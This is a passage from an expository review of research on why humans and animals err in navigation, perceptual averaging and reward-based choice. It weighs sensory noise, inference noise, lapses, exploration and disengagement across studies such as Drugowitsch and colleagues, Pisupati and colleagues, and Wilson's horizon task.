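The prediction is stronger evidence than the fit, because simple forgetting makes overshoots grow with distance. A dislike of effort could explain why people stop short on long routes, but not why the same people go too far on shorter ones.

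### Rational but mistaken

Inverse rational control extends this reasoning to any number of mistaken beliefs. Zhengwei Wu and colleagues published a version for discrete choices in 2020, and Kwon, Schrater and colleagues adapted it to continuous steering the same year in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. Kwon and colleagues distinguish the true parameters of the task, φ, which the experimenter knows, from the parameters the animal assumes, θ, which include how the joystick moves the animal, how noisy its senses are and how much it values each outcome. They call an animal "rational but not optimal" when it does what is best according to θ but θ differs from φ.

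First, a neural network that takes the assumed parameters θ as input learns to play the game well for every combination of them, much as the network in the bean-bag analysis learned to aim for every thrower. The computer then searches for the θ that makes the animal's actual steering most probable. Because the experimenter cannot see what the animal saw, the computer draws 50 plausible histories of observations for each path, averages over them, improves the estimate of θ and repeats.

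Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated players and recovered their parameters closely from 500 fireflies. This shows that the search works when the player belongs to the family of models the network has learned, but not that a real animal belongs to that family. If an animal forgets distance and no model in the family includes forgetting, the search will still return some θ, probably with a mistaken belief about speed, and the fit may look good. The method therefore needs a family that includes every serious rival model, and an experiment that makes those models behave differently.

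In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment, changing how the joystick worked from trial to trial. Sometimes its position set the player's speed, as in ordinary driving, and sometimes it mostly set the acceleration, as on ice. They adjusted the top speed so that a typical trip took about the same time either way, which rules out forgetting as an explanation for any difference. Players sat on a moving platform and could see the optic flow, feel the motion, or both, and they got no feedback on their accuracy.

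For a given target, people travelled further when the joystick controlled acceleration. They had not fully adapted to the change, and a model in which they misjudged the joystick's behaviour explained the errors well. The effect was largest when they could only feel their motion, as expected if people rely more on their internal model when they have less sensory information. A fixed dislike of travelling would have shortened all the trips, but would not by itself make their length depend on the joystick in this way.

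On average, though, the 2022 players stopped short, covering 88 per cent of the distance with optic flow alone and 76 per cent with the feeling of motion alone. The 2018 players had gone too far. The change of joystick doesn't explain the difference, because the 2022 players undershot most when the joystick controlled speed, as it did in 2018. A slow-speed prior alone cannot explain both results.

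Part of such a bias may come from how people respond rather than from how they perceive motion. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation from optic flow* (2025) found that people who saw identical displays underestimated their direction of travel when the range of possible responses was narrow and overestimated it when the range was wide. A researcher who inferred a prior from each set of answers separately would have got two different priors.

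When people report their position instead of steering to a remembered place, the effort of steering can't contribute to their errors. In *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* (2020), people moved along winding paths and reported their position at several stops. The analysis separated the effects of misjudged speed, forgetting, a constant bias, accumulating noise and errors in the report itself. Most of the error came from noise in people's sense of velocity, and an increase in that noise accounted for most of the decline with age.

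Some of what looks like noise in a group may be stable bias in its members. *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration by separating left and right trials* (2026) found that individuals steering through a virtual world had lasting tendencies to veer to one side, which an analysis of the whole group misses. If half of a group veers 5 degrees left and half 5 degrees right, and each person has a scatter of 5 degrees, the pooled data show no bias and a scatter of about 7 degrees, so a researcher would overestimate each person's noise.

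### Walking home from memory

Outside the firefly game, people usually have landmarks, whose positions they have to remember. In the homing task, a person walks to three places in turn, waits, and then tries to return to the first. In *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions of spatial uncertainties*, Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf (2024) modelled a walker who keeps an uncertain mental map and plans each step to get closer to the goal, save effort and stay oriented. The walker's steps and view of the landmarks are noisy, and the map becomes less certain with time.

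They simulated five experiments from three laboratories, all with the same settings. In three, the simulated endpoints were statistically indistinguishable from people's. In the other two, which had many more trials, the differences were significant, but the amount of scatter in each condition still matched.

To find out which noise mattered, Kessler and colleagues removed perceptual, memory and motor noise in every combination, giving eight models. No single source could reproduce the scatter in all conditions. Memory noise mattered most in every experiment. Removing perceptual noise made almost no difference in the experiment where people could see the whole layout before setting off, but perceptual noise mattered more where the goals appeared one at a time. When the experimenters secretly rotated the landmarks while people waited, people's endpoints shifted towards the rotated landmarks.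 Motor noise was necessary to explain this shift, because a walker whose steps are perfectly accurate has little reason to trust landmarks over their own sense of movement.

This is less conclusive than it sounds, because Kessler and colleagues set the noise levels by hand, within ranges suggested by earlier experiments. Removing one source while the others stay fixed shows how much it contributes in that particular model. It doesn't rule out that more of another source could have the same effect, the trade-off that made the steady-handed and unsteady timers indistinguishable. Each simulated trial took 5 to 10 minutes to compute, too long to refit all eight models properly, so the researchers tried 50 random sets of noise levels for each model and tested the best set on all five experiments. Some of the reduced models matched or beat the full one in particular experiments, but they did worse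 overall and needed implausible amounts of noise, up to ten times higher.

The walkers' endpoints contained little information about their costs. In the experiment Kessler and colleagues checked, changing the weights in the cost function affected the endpoints less than changing the noise did. Earlier work had found that such weights mainly affect the shape and speed of a path, so a researcher who wants to know what a walker values should record the whole walk.

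The same model casts doubt on an earlier finding that people combine landmarks and self-motion badly. Researchers had calculated the best weight for each cue from the scatter of people's endpoints with only that cue available, and people's actual weights did not match. Simulated walkers, which plan as well as their uncertainty allows, showed a similar mismatch. Endpoint scatter also includes noise from memory and walking, so it is a poor measure of how reliable a cue is. The evidence is better for the layout with one landmark than for the one with three, where the simulated walkers' two sets of weights were barely related.

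All these models assume that costs stay the same throughout a task. An animal whose goals change will look noisy under that assumption. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the inferred rewards change over time. Mice hunting crickets seemed to switch between a few objectives within a trial, and the inferred rewards of mice in a labyrinth changed as they learned it. The fitted models predicted actions that the researchers had left out of the fit.

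Good predictions don't show whether the mouse's values had changed. A mouse that loses sight of a cricket may change course because it no longer knows where the cricket is. If a model leaves out what the mouse can sense, the change of course could look like a new objective, just as uncertainty looked like a love of light in the simulated room. Experiments that vary reward and sensory information separately would help. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics in Naturalistic Foraging* (2026) did this with three freely moving monkeys, changing when rewards became available and how reliable the sensory cues were. The monkeys' foraging depended jointly on timing, uncertainty and the cost of acting, so reward rates alone could not explain it.

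## Judging the average of several stimuli: errors made in the reasoning

In Remington and colleagues' timing experiment, people added noise when they multiplied an interval in their heads. Computational noise of this kind could arise whenever people combine several pieces of information. Even if they see every piece clearly and press the button they meant to press, they may give different answers when the same question is repeated.

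### How a wrong rule can look like noise

Answers can vary even when the rule for combining the stimuli is fixed, as Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*. They imagine a politician who gets an approval rating from two polling companies every week. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100, so the best estimate gives their figures weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might take a plain average instead. If true approval stays at 60 per cent, the week-to-week standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and 2.6 for the plain average. The plain average varies more because it gives too much weight to the smaller poll, which has more sampling error.

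The amplification can be much larger. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that judged which way a striped pattern was tilted when each pixel had a little random noise. One detector was tuned to the pattern's stripes and the other to stripes half as wide. After the researchers equalized the detectors' average responses, the second detector's responses had a standard deviation 54 times larger. A researcher who saw only those responses would probably attribute this variability to very poor eyesight.

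In complex tasks, people have to use approximate rules. Nobody has a complete model of what cars look like, and someone who has never seen a convertible may not know how to classify one. Even with a complete model, an exact calculation can take too long. For example, the time needed to work out which odours are in a mixture grows exponentially with the number of possible odours. A larger brain would not necessarily help, because extra neurons average out independent noise but do not correct a wrong rule.

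An experimenter could test the two explanations by swapping one moving pattern for another that carries the same information but suits the visual system better. The scatter should shrink if it comes from a rule that fits some patterns better than others, and stay the same if it comes from internal noise. The result would also affect the evidence that people expect slow speeds, since the "sensory noise" in the models behind that evidence may partly measure how badly the visual system processes a particular pattern.

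### Adding up tilted patterns

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, tried to measure how much of the variability in people's choices arises when they combine the stimuli. People saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three a second, and had to decide which of two "decks" the patterns came from. The tilts in one deck centred on 45 degrees left of vertical and those in the other on 45 degrees right, but both were so spread out that a single pattern gave little evidence about which deck it came from.

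The best strategy is to add up the evidence from each pattern and choose the first deck if the total is positive. For a pattern tilted by θ, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first deck is sin(2θ), so a pattern at 45 degrees counts 1, a vertical one counts 0, and one at −45 degrees counts −1.

Errors can enter when people see a pattern, when they add its evidence to the total, or when they turn the total into a response. If all three kinds of error are random, the variance of the total error after n patterns is roughly

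n·(sensory variance) + (n − 1)·(inference variance) + (response variance)

The middle term has n − 1 because adding up n patterns takes n − 1 additions. Response noise enters only once per sequence, so varying the sequence length separates it from sensory and inference noise. Those two both grow with n, but the tilts help to tell them apart, because the effect of a sensory error depends on the pattern's tilt and errors in adding do not. Misreading a vertical pattern by 2.4 degrees changes its evidence from 0 to 0.08, while the same mistake with a pattern at 45 degrees changes it only from 1 to 0.996.

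The variability of people's choices around the best ones grew roughly in proportion to the number of patterns, which rules out response noise as the main cause. Sensory noise alone could explain the choices only if people could not reliably distinguish tilts that differed by less than 19 degrees. With three decks, this threshold rose to 23 degrees, although the patterns looked the same.

A second experiment measured eyesight directly. On half the trials, chosen unpredictably, a tone accompanied the last pattern and told people to classify that pattern alone. Their threshold was 2.4 degrees, against the 21 degrees needed to explain their errors on the ordinary trials. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources together, they got these shares for the two-deck task:

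| Source of error | Effect of a longer sequence | Share, first experiment | Share, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Grows, mainly through patterns near vertical or horizontal | 6% | 1% |
| Inference | Grows, whatever the tilts | 89% | 96% |
| Response | Stays the same | 5% | 3% |

People may have seen the last pattern better than the earlier ones because nothing follows it. That could raise the sensory share somewhat, but the gap between 2.4 and 21 degrees is large. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* applied the same model to people who had taken either ketamine or a placebo, and again detected errors only at the inference stage. In Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart's *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, people were right 77 per cent of the time in a related task. The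 best strategy would have been right 87 per cent of the time, even with their visual noise.

The shares of error due to sensory noise and to computation depend on the task. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes later work on visual search. Computational errors there were about as large when people could look for as long as they liked, but sensory noise contributed more when viewing time was short.

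A researcher who overlooks inference noise could mistake it for a change in motivation. If every addition contributes the same amount of independent noise, the standard deviation of the total is almost four times as large after 16 patterns as after 2. Someone who fitted a softmax rule separately to each sequence length would find that the temperature rose with length, and might conclude that the person cared less about long sequences.

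### Showing the same sequence twice

The inference share includes fixed errors as well as random ones, because someone who always gives too much weight to the latest pattern also departs from the best choices. The researcher can separate the two by showing the same stimulus twice.

Suppose a person choosing between two answers is right 75 per cent of the time. If the errors come from independent noise and every stimulus is equally hard, the two answers agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. If they come from a fixed wrong rule, the person makes the same mistakes again and the answers always agree. Real stimuli vary in difficulty, however, and people may change during a session. All four people in this table are right 75 per cent of the time:

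| What the person does | Agreement, both showings in the same half of the session | Agreement, showings in different halves |
|---|---|---|
| Errs at random, all sequences equally hard | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Always right on half the sequences, guesses on the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Follows a fixed wrong rule | 100% | 100% |
| Always right on half the sequences; on the rest, always answers "left" before the break and "right" after it | 100% | 50% |

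The guesser shows why researchers have to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from noise alone for the actual stimuli. Drugowitsch and colleagues did this in a third experiment, in which 18 people unknowingly saw each sequence twice. Their two answers agreed more often than expected from noise alone, but still differed on a substantial share of the pairs. Fixed biases accounted for 33 per cent of the departures from the best rule with two decks and 37 per cent with three. The rest were random, and only a small part of the randomness came from the senses or the response.

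To find out what the fixed biases were, the researchers also repeated sequences with the patterns in a different order, or with each tilt mirrored around the average tilt of its deck. Neither change affects the total evidence, but both made people's answers less consistent. People gave too much weight to recent patterns and to patterns near vertical or horizontal. With two decks, the modelled biases explained 72 per cent of the fixed part.

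The test can go wrong if the first answer influences the second, or if the person's decision rule changes between them. Someone who recognises a sequence and repeats their earlier answer will seem to have a stronger fixed bias than they do, though nobody in this experiment reported noticing the repeats. Slow drift has the opposite effect. It makes a rule that is fixed at any given moment look random across the session, as with the person who switches from "left" to "right". Drugowitsch and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between repeats that were close together and repeats that were far apart, which is good evidence against slow drift.

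Faster fluctuations are harder to exclude. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times. The errors depended on one another over long stretches of the series. A bias that lasts only a few trials will change between even the closest repeats, so it will show up in the test as noise.

The test also cannot distinguish randomness in the adding from a wrong rule that amplifies small errors in seeing, because the experimenter can repeat the picture exactly but not the person's view of it. For example, a person might count each pattern as simply "left" or "right", however far it tilts, so that a tiny misreading switches a nearly vertical pattern from one side to the other. With the eyesight people showed in the second experiment, only about 2 patterns in 100 would change sides, too few to explain most of the variability,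 but other rules might amplify errors more. The result is still evidence against the idea that people's errors come mostly from wrong rules rather than noise, although Beck and colleagues made their strongest claims about tasks such as recognising objects, which are much more complex than adding up tilts.

### When the noise has no clear address

People may also combine information badly because they have learned it badly. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) removed the need to learn the prior by showing it on the screen. Twenty-four people saw a row of 100 dots representing children, one of whom had thrown a ball, and had to work out which child threw it from where it landed. The thrower was more likely to be where the dots were dense, and the row changed on every trial.

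People relied more on the ball when it was a reliable clue and when the dots were spread out, as Bayes' rule requires, but not by exactly the right amount. Relative to the best possible performance, they did about as well with two clusters of dots as with one. People had trouble with two-peaked priors in earlier experiments, probably because such priors are hard to learn rather than hard to use.

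Acerbi and colleagues compared many models that combined different sources of error. The best one included noise in judging the shape of the prior from the dots, a slightly wrong estimate of the ball's reliability, occasional lapses and a noisy posterior. It fitted better than models in which people choose each child in proportion to how likely that child is to have thrown the ball, or average a few random draws from the posterior. But the noisy posterior could reflect variability in either the inference or the choice of response. Each trial had only one prior and one clue, so the researchers could not use the number of steps to separate these two sources, as was possible with the tilted patterns.

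The most common experiment in perception research has the same weakness. A person reports whether a sound came from the left or the right, and the researcher plots the proportion of "right" answers against the sound's position. The slope of the curve measures only the total noise. Someone with 3 degrees of sensory noise and 4 degrees of independent computational noise has a total of 5 degrees, and so does someone with the two amounts reversed.

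Shivkumar, Cappelloni and colleagues show in *Inferring sources of suboptimality in perceptual decision making* that such data cannot separate sensory noise from approximate computation. They could separate the two in a task where people also saw lights that gave no clue to the correct answer, because the observer in their model has to work out whether a light and a sound belong together. When the stimuli lasted longer, sensory noise fell and the computations became more precise.

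If people add noise while combining information, they ought to allow for it. Remington and colleagues' participants did, but *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) argues that people are often blind to it. In six experiments, people judged the average tilt of an array of striped patterns, and the researchers attribute participants' biases to ignoring the noise that enters during averaging.

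A researcher can misjudge people's prior if those people ignore some of their own noise. Suppose someone's prior has a variance of 4, their sensory noise a variance of 1 and their computational noise a variance of 3. They should give their noisy average a weight of 0.5, but if they ignore the computational noise they will give it 0.8. A researcher who knows the total noise, and assumes that the person knows it too, will infer a prior variance of 16 rather than 4.

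### Simplified information and mistaken change

An apparent limit on reasoning may be a shortcut that suits the task. In an experiment by Yeon and Rahnev (2020), people briefly saw an array of circles in four colours and then chose which of the colours offered as answers had been the most common. Their choices suggested that they kept only the colour that had seemed most common, and guessed when it was not among the options.

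The most common colour was always among the options, so people had little reason to remember the others. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) sometimes offered only two of the less common colours. Over three experiments, they made knowing about every colour increasingly useful. A model in which people keep one colour fitted best in the first experiment, a model in which they keep two fitted best in the second, and a model in which they keep all four fitted best in the third. The first result is weak, because the models fitted almost equally well. But the shift makes it unlikely that people can keep only one colour, and it means some apparently random guesses follow from what people chose to notice.

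People also confuse noise with change. If a drive to work takes unusually long because of a broken-down lorry, the driver should ignore the delay, but if the cause is new roadworks, the driver should change route. As with the moving dot, the Kalman gain should be higher when change is faster and lower when there is more noise. Someone with a gain of 0.5 should lower it to about 0.3 if the variance of the noise quadruples. If they wrongly think that noise and change have both increased by the same factor, they will keep it at 0.5.

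In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose between shapes whose wins and losses varied, sometimes because of noise and sometimes because the averages changed. People learned faster when the averages changed more, as they should, but showed no consistent response to noise. When the averages were fairly stable, more noise even made them learn faster.

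A Bayesian observer model behaved the same way once the researchers made its estimates of noise and change much coarser, at the extreme just "high" or "low". It also predicted choices better than standard learning models, after a penalty for the number of parameters. On this account, people apply a sensible rule to poor estimates of noise and change, but a researcher who assumed those estimates were accurate would think people overreacted to chance.

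### Whether imprecision is efficient

On the resource-rational view, people make the best use of limited time, energy and attention, so precise reasoning may not be worth the resources it takes. Glimcher (2022) argues in *Efficiently irrational* that inconsistent choices reflect an optimal balance between how precisely the brain represents the value of options, including sums of money, and the biological resources that precision requires.

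*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* works out one version. If a sharper belief costs more, at a rate λ, the best belief after each new observation is

new belief ∝ (old belief × likelihood)^(1/(1+λ))

Old evidence passes through this step repeatedly, so it fades. With λ = 0.1, a pattern seen seven places before the last counts about half as much as the last one. This could explain why people give too much weight to recent patterns. But a person who thinks the deck might change halfway through should also discount old evidence, and the paper notes that this belief produces much the same fading. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest a third reason, that recent patterns deserve more trust when each addition is noisy because they have been through less processing. Better pay for accuracy should reduce the fading if precision takes effort, and convincing people that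 the deck never changes should reduce it if they believe that it might.

Random variation may also be useful. Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain explores possible explanations by moving randomly between similar ones, with occasional large jumps. This would account for errors that depend on earlier errors and are sometimes very large. The models that Acerbi and colleagues rejected drew independent samples, so their result is not direct evidence against this proposal.

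The resource-rational view can explain any amount of imprecision by giving the right weight to the resources that precision uses, so it is hard to test if researchers can choose that weight after seeing the data. A better test is whether precision responds to incentives and demands. A research project summarised by CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, sets out to examine this. The experiment with coloured circles offers some support, because people kept more information when they needed it. The evidence from the tilted patterns is less clear. Accuracy did not improve with practice or decline with fatigue, and Drugowitsch and colleagues concluded that people were near their maximum precision. But they did not vary the reward for a correct answer, so people may have settled on a level of effort that seemed good enough.

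If people reason more precisely when more is at stake, researchers cannot treat noise as independent of value. Suppose an experimenter doubles the rewards and the person's choices become half as noisy. In the softmax rule, the ratio of the value gap to the temperature then rises fourfold, so a researcher who held the temperature fixed would conclude that the rewards had become four times as valuable. Varying the length of the sequences at both levels of pay would help distinguish more careful adding from a stronger preference for being right. More careful adding should make the scatter grow more slowly with length, whereas a stronger preference for being right should lower the response noise by the same amount at every length.

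## Rare wrong choices in rats and people: inattention or exploration

Errors in seeing a stimulus, or in adding up several stimuli, should become very rare when the evidence is strong. Yet rats and people get some of the easiest trials wrong. These lapses may be accidents, in which the animal was inattentive or moved the wrong way. They may also be exploration, in which an animal that is unsure how much reward each action brings sometimes tests the one that looks worse.

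### Curves that level off too early

Researchers usually detect lapses with a psychometric curve, which plots how often someone gives a particular answer against the strength of the stimulus. Suppose a rat has to go right when it hears more than 12.5 clicks a second and left when it hears fewer. If sensory noise were the only source of error, the proportion of right turns would climb in an S-shape from 0 per cent for very slow clicks to 100 per cent for very fast ones. Real curves often level off before they get there, for example at 10 and 90 per cent. The usual formula is

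P(right | x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·Φ((x − μ)/σ)

where x is the click rate, μ is the midpoint of the curve, σ is the sensory noise, and Φ is the S-shaped curve that Gaussian noise produces. The lapse rate is γ for slow clicks and λ for fast ones.

Leaving lapses out of the formula makes the senses seem noisier than they are. A rat with perfect hearing that lapses on 10 per cent of fast trials will be right 90 per cent of the time at 16 clicks a second. A researcher who attributed its errors to sensory noise alone would infer a σ of 2.7 clicks a second. Researchers have therefore long estimated lapses, but mostly as a nuisance to remove.

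### Rats judging clicks and flashes

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, studied lapses themselves. Seventeen rats judged one-second series of clicks, flashes or both, at 9 to 16 events a second. They earned a drop of water by going right after a fast series or left after a slow one. Their average lapse rate, summed over the two ends of the curve, was 21 per cent with clicks alone, 17 per cent with flashes alone and 6 per cent with both.

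Motor slips cannot explain this difference if they happen at a fixed rate, because a rat should slip equally often whatever it has heard or seen. The difference also helps with an older puzzle. Animals had sometimes seemed to combine sight and hearing better than is theoretically possible. For independent noise, the best achievable σ with both senses is given by

1/σ_both² = 1/σ_sound² + 1/σ_light²

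When Pisupati and colleagues ignored lapses, or assumed the same lapse rate in every condition, their rats also seemed to beat this limit. When the researchers let the lapse rate vary between conditions, the rats' performance was indistinguishable from the limit.

Inattention could still explain the result, since clicks and flashes together are harder to ignore than either alone. To test this, the researchers added "neutral" trials, in which the clicks varied as usual but the light always flashed 12 times a second, too close to the boundary to help much. These trials were as noticeable as the other combined trials, and a rat could not tell them apart without attending to them. If inattention caused the lapses, the curve should be shallower on neutral trials, but the rats should lapse as often as on other combined trials. They lapsed more, about as often as with clicks alone. This is some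 evidence against inattention, although the comparison used only five rats, and only three of them lapsed often enough to need a model with lapses.

### Changing the reward on one side

In the exploration model, the rat follows a softmax choice rule with temperature T. It makes some errors even on the easiest trials, because the gap in value between actions is at most the value of a drop of water. The temperature rises when the rat is less sure how much reward each action brings. Ambiguous stimuli keep it unsure, because when it cannot tell whether a series was fast or slow, it does not know which rule its reward has confirmed. This would explain the extra lapses on neutral trials.

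On an easy fast trial, going right is worth r_right and going left is worth nothing, so

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(r_right/T))

The formula for γ is the same but uses r_left. Changing the reward on the right should therefore change lapses on fast trials only. An inattentive rat doesn't know which kind of trial it is on, so a larger reward on the right makes it guess "right" more often. This reduces errors on fast trials but increases them on slow ones.

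The table gives predictions for a made-up rat that lapses on 10 per cent of fast trials and 10 per cent of slow trials when both sides give a 24-microlitre reward. The inattentive version misses one stimulus in five and guesses on those trials by the same softmax rule, using the average reward on each side. Each cell shows lapses on fast trials, then on slow trials.

| Reward | Exploration | Inattention | Motor slips |
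|---|---|---|---|
| 24 microlitres on both sides | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Right raised to 36 | 4%, 10% | 7%, 13% | 10%, 10% |
| Right lowered to 16 | 19%, 10% | 12%, 8% | 10%, 10% |
| Wrong left turns on fast trials pay half the time | 25%, 10% | 13%, 7% | 10%, 10% |

Pisupati and colleagues made all three changes, using three rats for each change in drop size and five for the rewards for wrong turns. Each time, lapses changed in the direction that exploration predicts on fast trials and did not change on slow trials. Rewarding wrong turns is a useful check on motivation. It increases the overall reward, so if the rats had been lapsing out of boredom, they should have lapsed less.

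On a few trials, mixed in at random, a light showed which port had water. The rats went to the lit port about 99 per cent of the time whatever the sizes of the drops, so the larger drop did not simply attract them to one side.

The researchers then looked for where the brain computes these values. They used the drug muscimol to silence one side of either the secondary motor cortex or the posterior striatum, two areas that receive both visual and auditory signals. The rats lapsed more on trials that required a turn to the opposite side, whether they had heard clicks, seen flashes or both. In rats trained on the reverse rule, the effect again followed the side of the turn rather than the speed of the clicks. Weaker sensory evidence should have shifted the curve sideways instead. The rats could still go to a lit port on either side, so the drug had not stopped them from turning. In 13 of 19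 fits to individual animals, the best explanation was that the drug had scaled down the value of turning to the opposite side, and in the other six it was that the drug had added to the effort of that turn.

These experiments are good evidence that lapses depend on what each action is worth, but weaker evidence that lapses have a purpose. The softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities as a rule that adds random noise (from a logistic distribution) to the difference between two values and then picks whichever action comes out higher. A rat that compared values imprecisely and learned nothing from its mistakes could therefore respond to the reward changes in the same way as a rat that was exploring.

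The rats also completed about 20,000 trials each in the main data set, so they had little left to discover. Pisupati and colleagues suggest that they may have kept exploring because they believed the rules could change. If so, rats that lapse more should adapt faster when an experimenter changes the rewards without warning. Clumsy comparison gives no such advantage if the rats learn equally well from whatever they choose. But even accidental choices can reveal a change, so the experimenter would also need to check whether lapses become more common when the environment is less stable.

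### Spells of disengagement

A psychometric curve averages over a whole session, which can hide changes in behaviour. Suppose a rat spends a tenth of the session going left whatever it hears, another tenth going right whatever it hears, and the rest paying attention. Its curve levels off at 10 and 90 per cent, like that of a rat that explores on random trials.

The order of the trials distinguishes the two rats. After the explorer wrongly goes left on an easy fast trial, it has a 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake on the next trial if that trial is also easy and fast. For the other rat, the chance is about 98 per cent if its spells last 50 trials on average.

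Mice do seem to have such spells. They alternate between an engaged state, in which they rely heavily on the stimulus, and biased states, in which they make many more errors. Each state lasts tens to hundreds of trials, and a mouse often switches several times in a session. The evidence comes from a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of choices and gives each state its own rule for turning stimuli into choices. In one set of 181,530 choices, mice gave the same answer more than five times in a row on 6,111 occasions. A three-state model produced at least that many long runs in 15 of 100 simulations, while two ordinary lapse models never did when simulated. The three-state model captures the clustering better, but it still usually produces too few long runs.

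Later work found similar states in other tasks and tried to explain the switches. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) reports that mice judging sounds or images switched between several levels of performance, and that their arousal and spontaneous movements predicted which level they were in. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) extends the hidden Markov model to study what drives the switches. In rats, *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) combines hidden states with a model in which evidence builds up until the animal decides. It finds states similar to those from the standard method, and in two representative animals the states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus affected the choice. A link with arousal fits drowsiness or distraction more naturally than a plan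 to gather information, though an alert animal might also explore more.

Disengagement might explain the results of Pisupati and colleagues if disengaged rats still used the stimulus, but less well. The trial types were mixed at random, so a rat could not be in a different state before neutral trials than before the others. If disengaged rats ignored the stimulus completely, they would therefore lapse equally often on both. But suppose sensory noise is 1 click a second on ordinary combined trials and 1.5 on neutral ones, and quadruples during the fifth of the session when the rat is disengaged. At 16 events a second, the rat then makes errors on about 4 per cent of ordinary trials and 6 per cent of neutral ones. Someone fitting a model that assumes constant noise could mistake that difference for a difference in lapses.

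Disengagement could mimic the one-sided effect of reward. If a bigger reward on the right shortened the disengaged spells in which the rat always went left, and the rat spent the extra time engaged, it would lapse less often on fast trials and just as often on slow ones. The trials with a lit port weaken this explanation, because a rat with such spells would have missed many lights on the right. But a light might regain a distracted rat's attention.

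The average curves therefore cannot show whether lapses come from disengagement or exploration. Researchers could combine the two methods by changing the reward on one side while estimating the hidden states. If lapses reflect disengagement, the change in reward should affect how long the biased states last. If they reflect trial-by-trial exploration, the change should affect the error rate within the engaged state. Bouts of exploration are harder to distinguish from disengagement because they would also produce clusters of errors.

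### One choice left or six

With people, an experimenter can change how useful exploration is while keeping the immediate choice the same. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the horizon task to do this and reported it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). A person plays short games with two slot machines, each giving a random number of points around its own fixed average. The computer dictates the first four plays, then the person makes either one free choice or six. Researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game.

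Suppose each machine has been played twice, with averages of 52 points for the left and 48 for the right, and single payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points. With no other information, the right machine has a 31 per cent chance of being the better one. Someone with one choice remaining should play the left machine, because they will have no use for anything they learn. With six choices remaining, they may gain by trying the right machine, because they can keep playing it if it turns out to be better.

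Wilson and colleagues measured random exploration by how often people chose the machine with the lower observed average when both had been played equally often. In other games, people had seen one machine once and the other three times, and choosing the less familiar one counted as directed exploration. Both kinds of exploration increased when people had six choices left, and the researchers concluded that people can control the variability of their choices and use it to explore.

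The comparison between games matters more than the amount of variability in either. Some people are careless, and some like or dislike unfamiliar options even when they have nothing to gain from learning about them. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) explains that the games with one free choice provide a baseline for these differences, so only the increase above it counts as exploration.

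In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) repeated the experiment with 65 people and found both increases again. They also showed people the same games twice without telling them, as Drugowitsch and colleagues did with tilted patterns. People sometimes chose differently the second time, but less often than they would have if the noise were independent each time. Wang and Wilson estimated that a fixed response to the displayed payouts explained about 14 per cent of the variance, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 29.

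The estimated share of the fixed part is probably too low. In simulations, the method underestimated that part's standard deviation by about a third, and correcting for this would raise the share to roughly a quarter. The remainder is only an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes the effects of anything that differed between the two showings, such as where people looked or what they remembered from earlier games.

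Both parts increased in about the same proportion when more choices remained. Caring less about rewards looks the same as choosing more noisily, so people with six choices left may be giving less weight to the points they have seen rather than adding randomness. That would also make any existing preference for the unfamiliar machine look stronger, even if people wanted the information no more than before.

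### Whether the extra variability is deliberate

A longer horizon makes exploration more useful, but it also makes the best choice harder to work out. Wang and Wilson acknowledge that calculation errors would probably be larger in the longer games. Some of the increase in variability could therefore come from these errors rather than from exploration.

Several findings suggest that random and directed exploration have different causes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (2017) reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020), people's willingness to wait for rewards was related only to directed exploration. If people explored randomly to get better rewards later, we might expect patient people to do it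 more. But a missing correlation is weak evidence, because imprecise measures can also produce one.

Evidence from ageing, however, suggests that difficulty alone does not cause the extra variability. Older adults generally find demanding calculations harder, yet *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) finds that they show less random exploration. It suggests that the difference lies in how much evidence people gather before they choose. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) finds that exploration can be measured in several slot-machine tasks, including this one, but is not linked to scores on personality or psychiatric questionnaires. Rats in a spatial version of the horizon task also sought out information, but the number of remaining choices affected them in the opposite way from people, so results from people are an uncertain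 guide to why rats lapse.

### Noise in learning from rewards

People may also choose the worse machine because they have misjudged what it pays. A simple learner keeps a running estimate, V, for each machine and updates it after a reward r:

new V = V + α·(r − V) + ε

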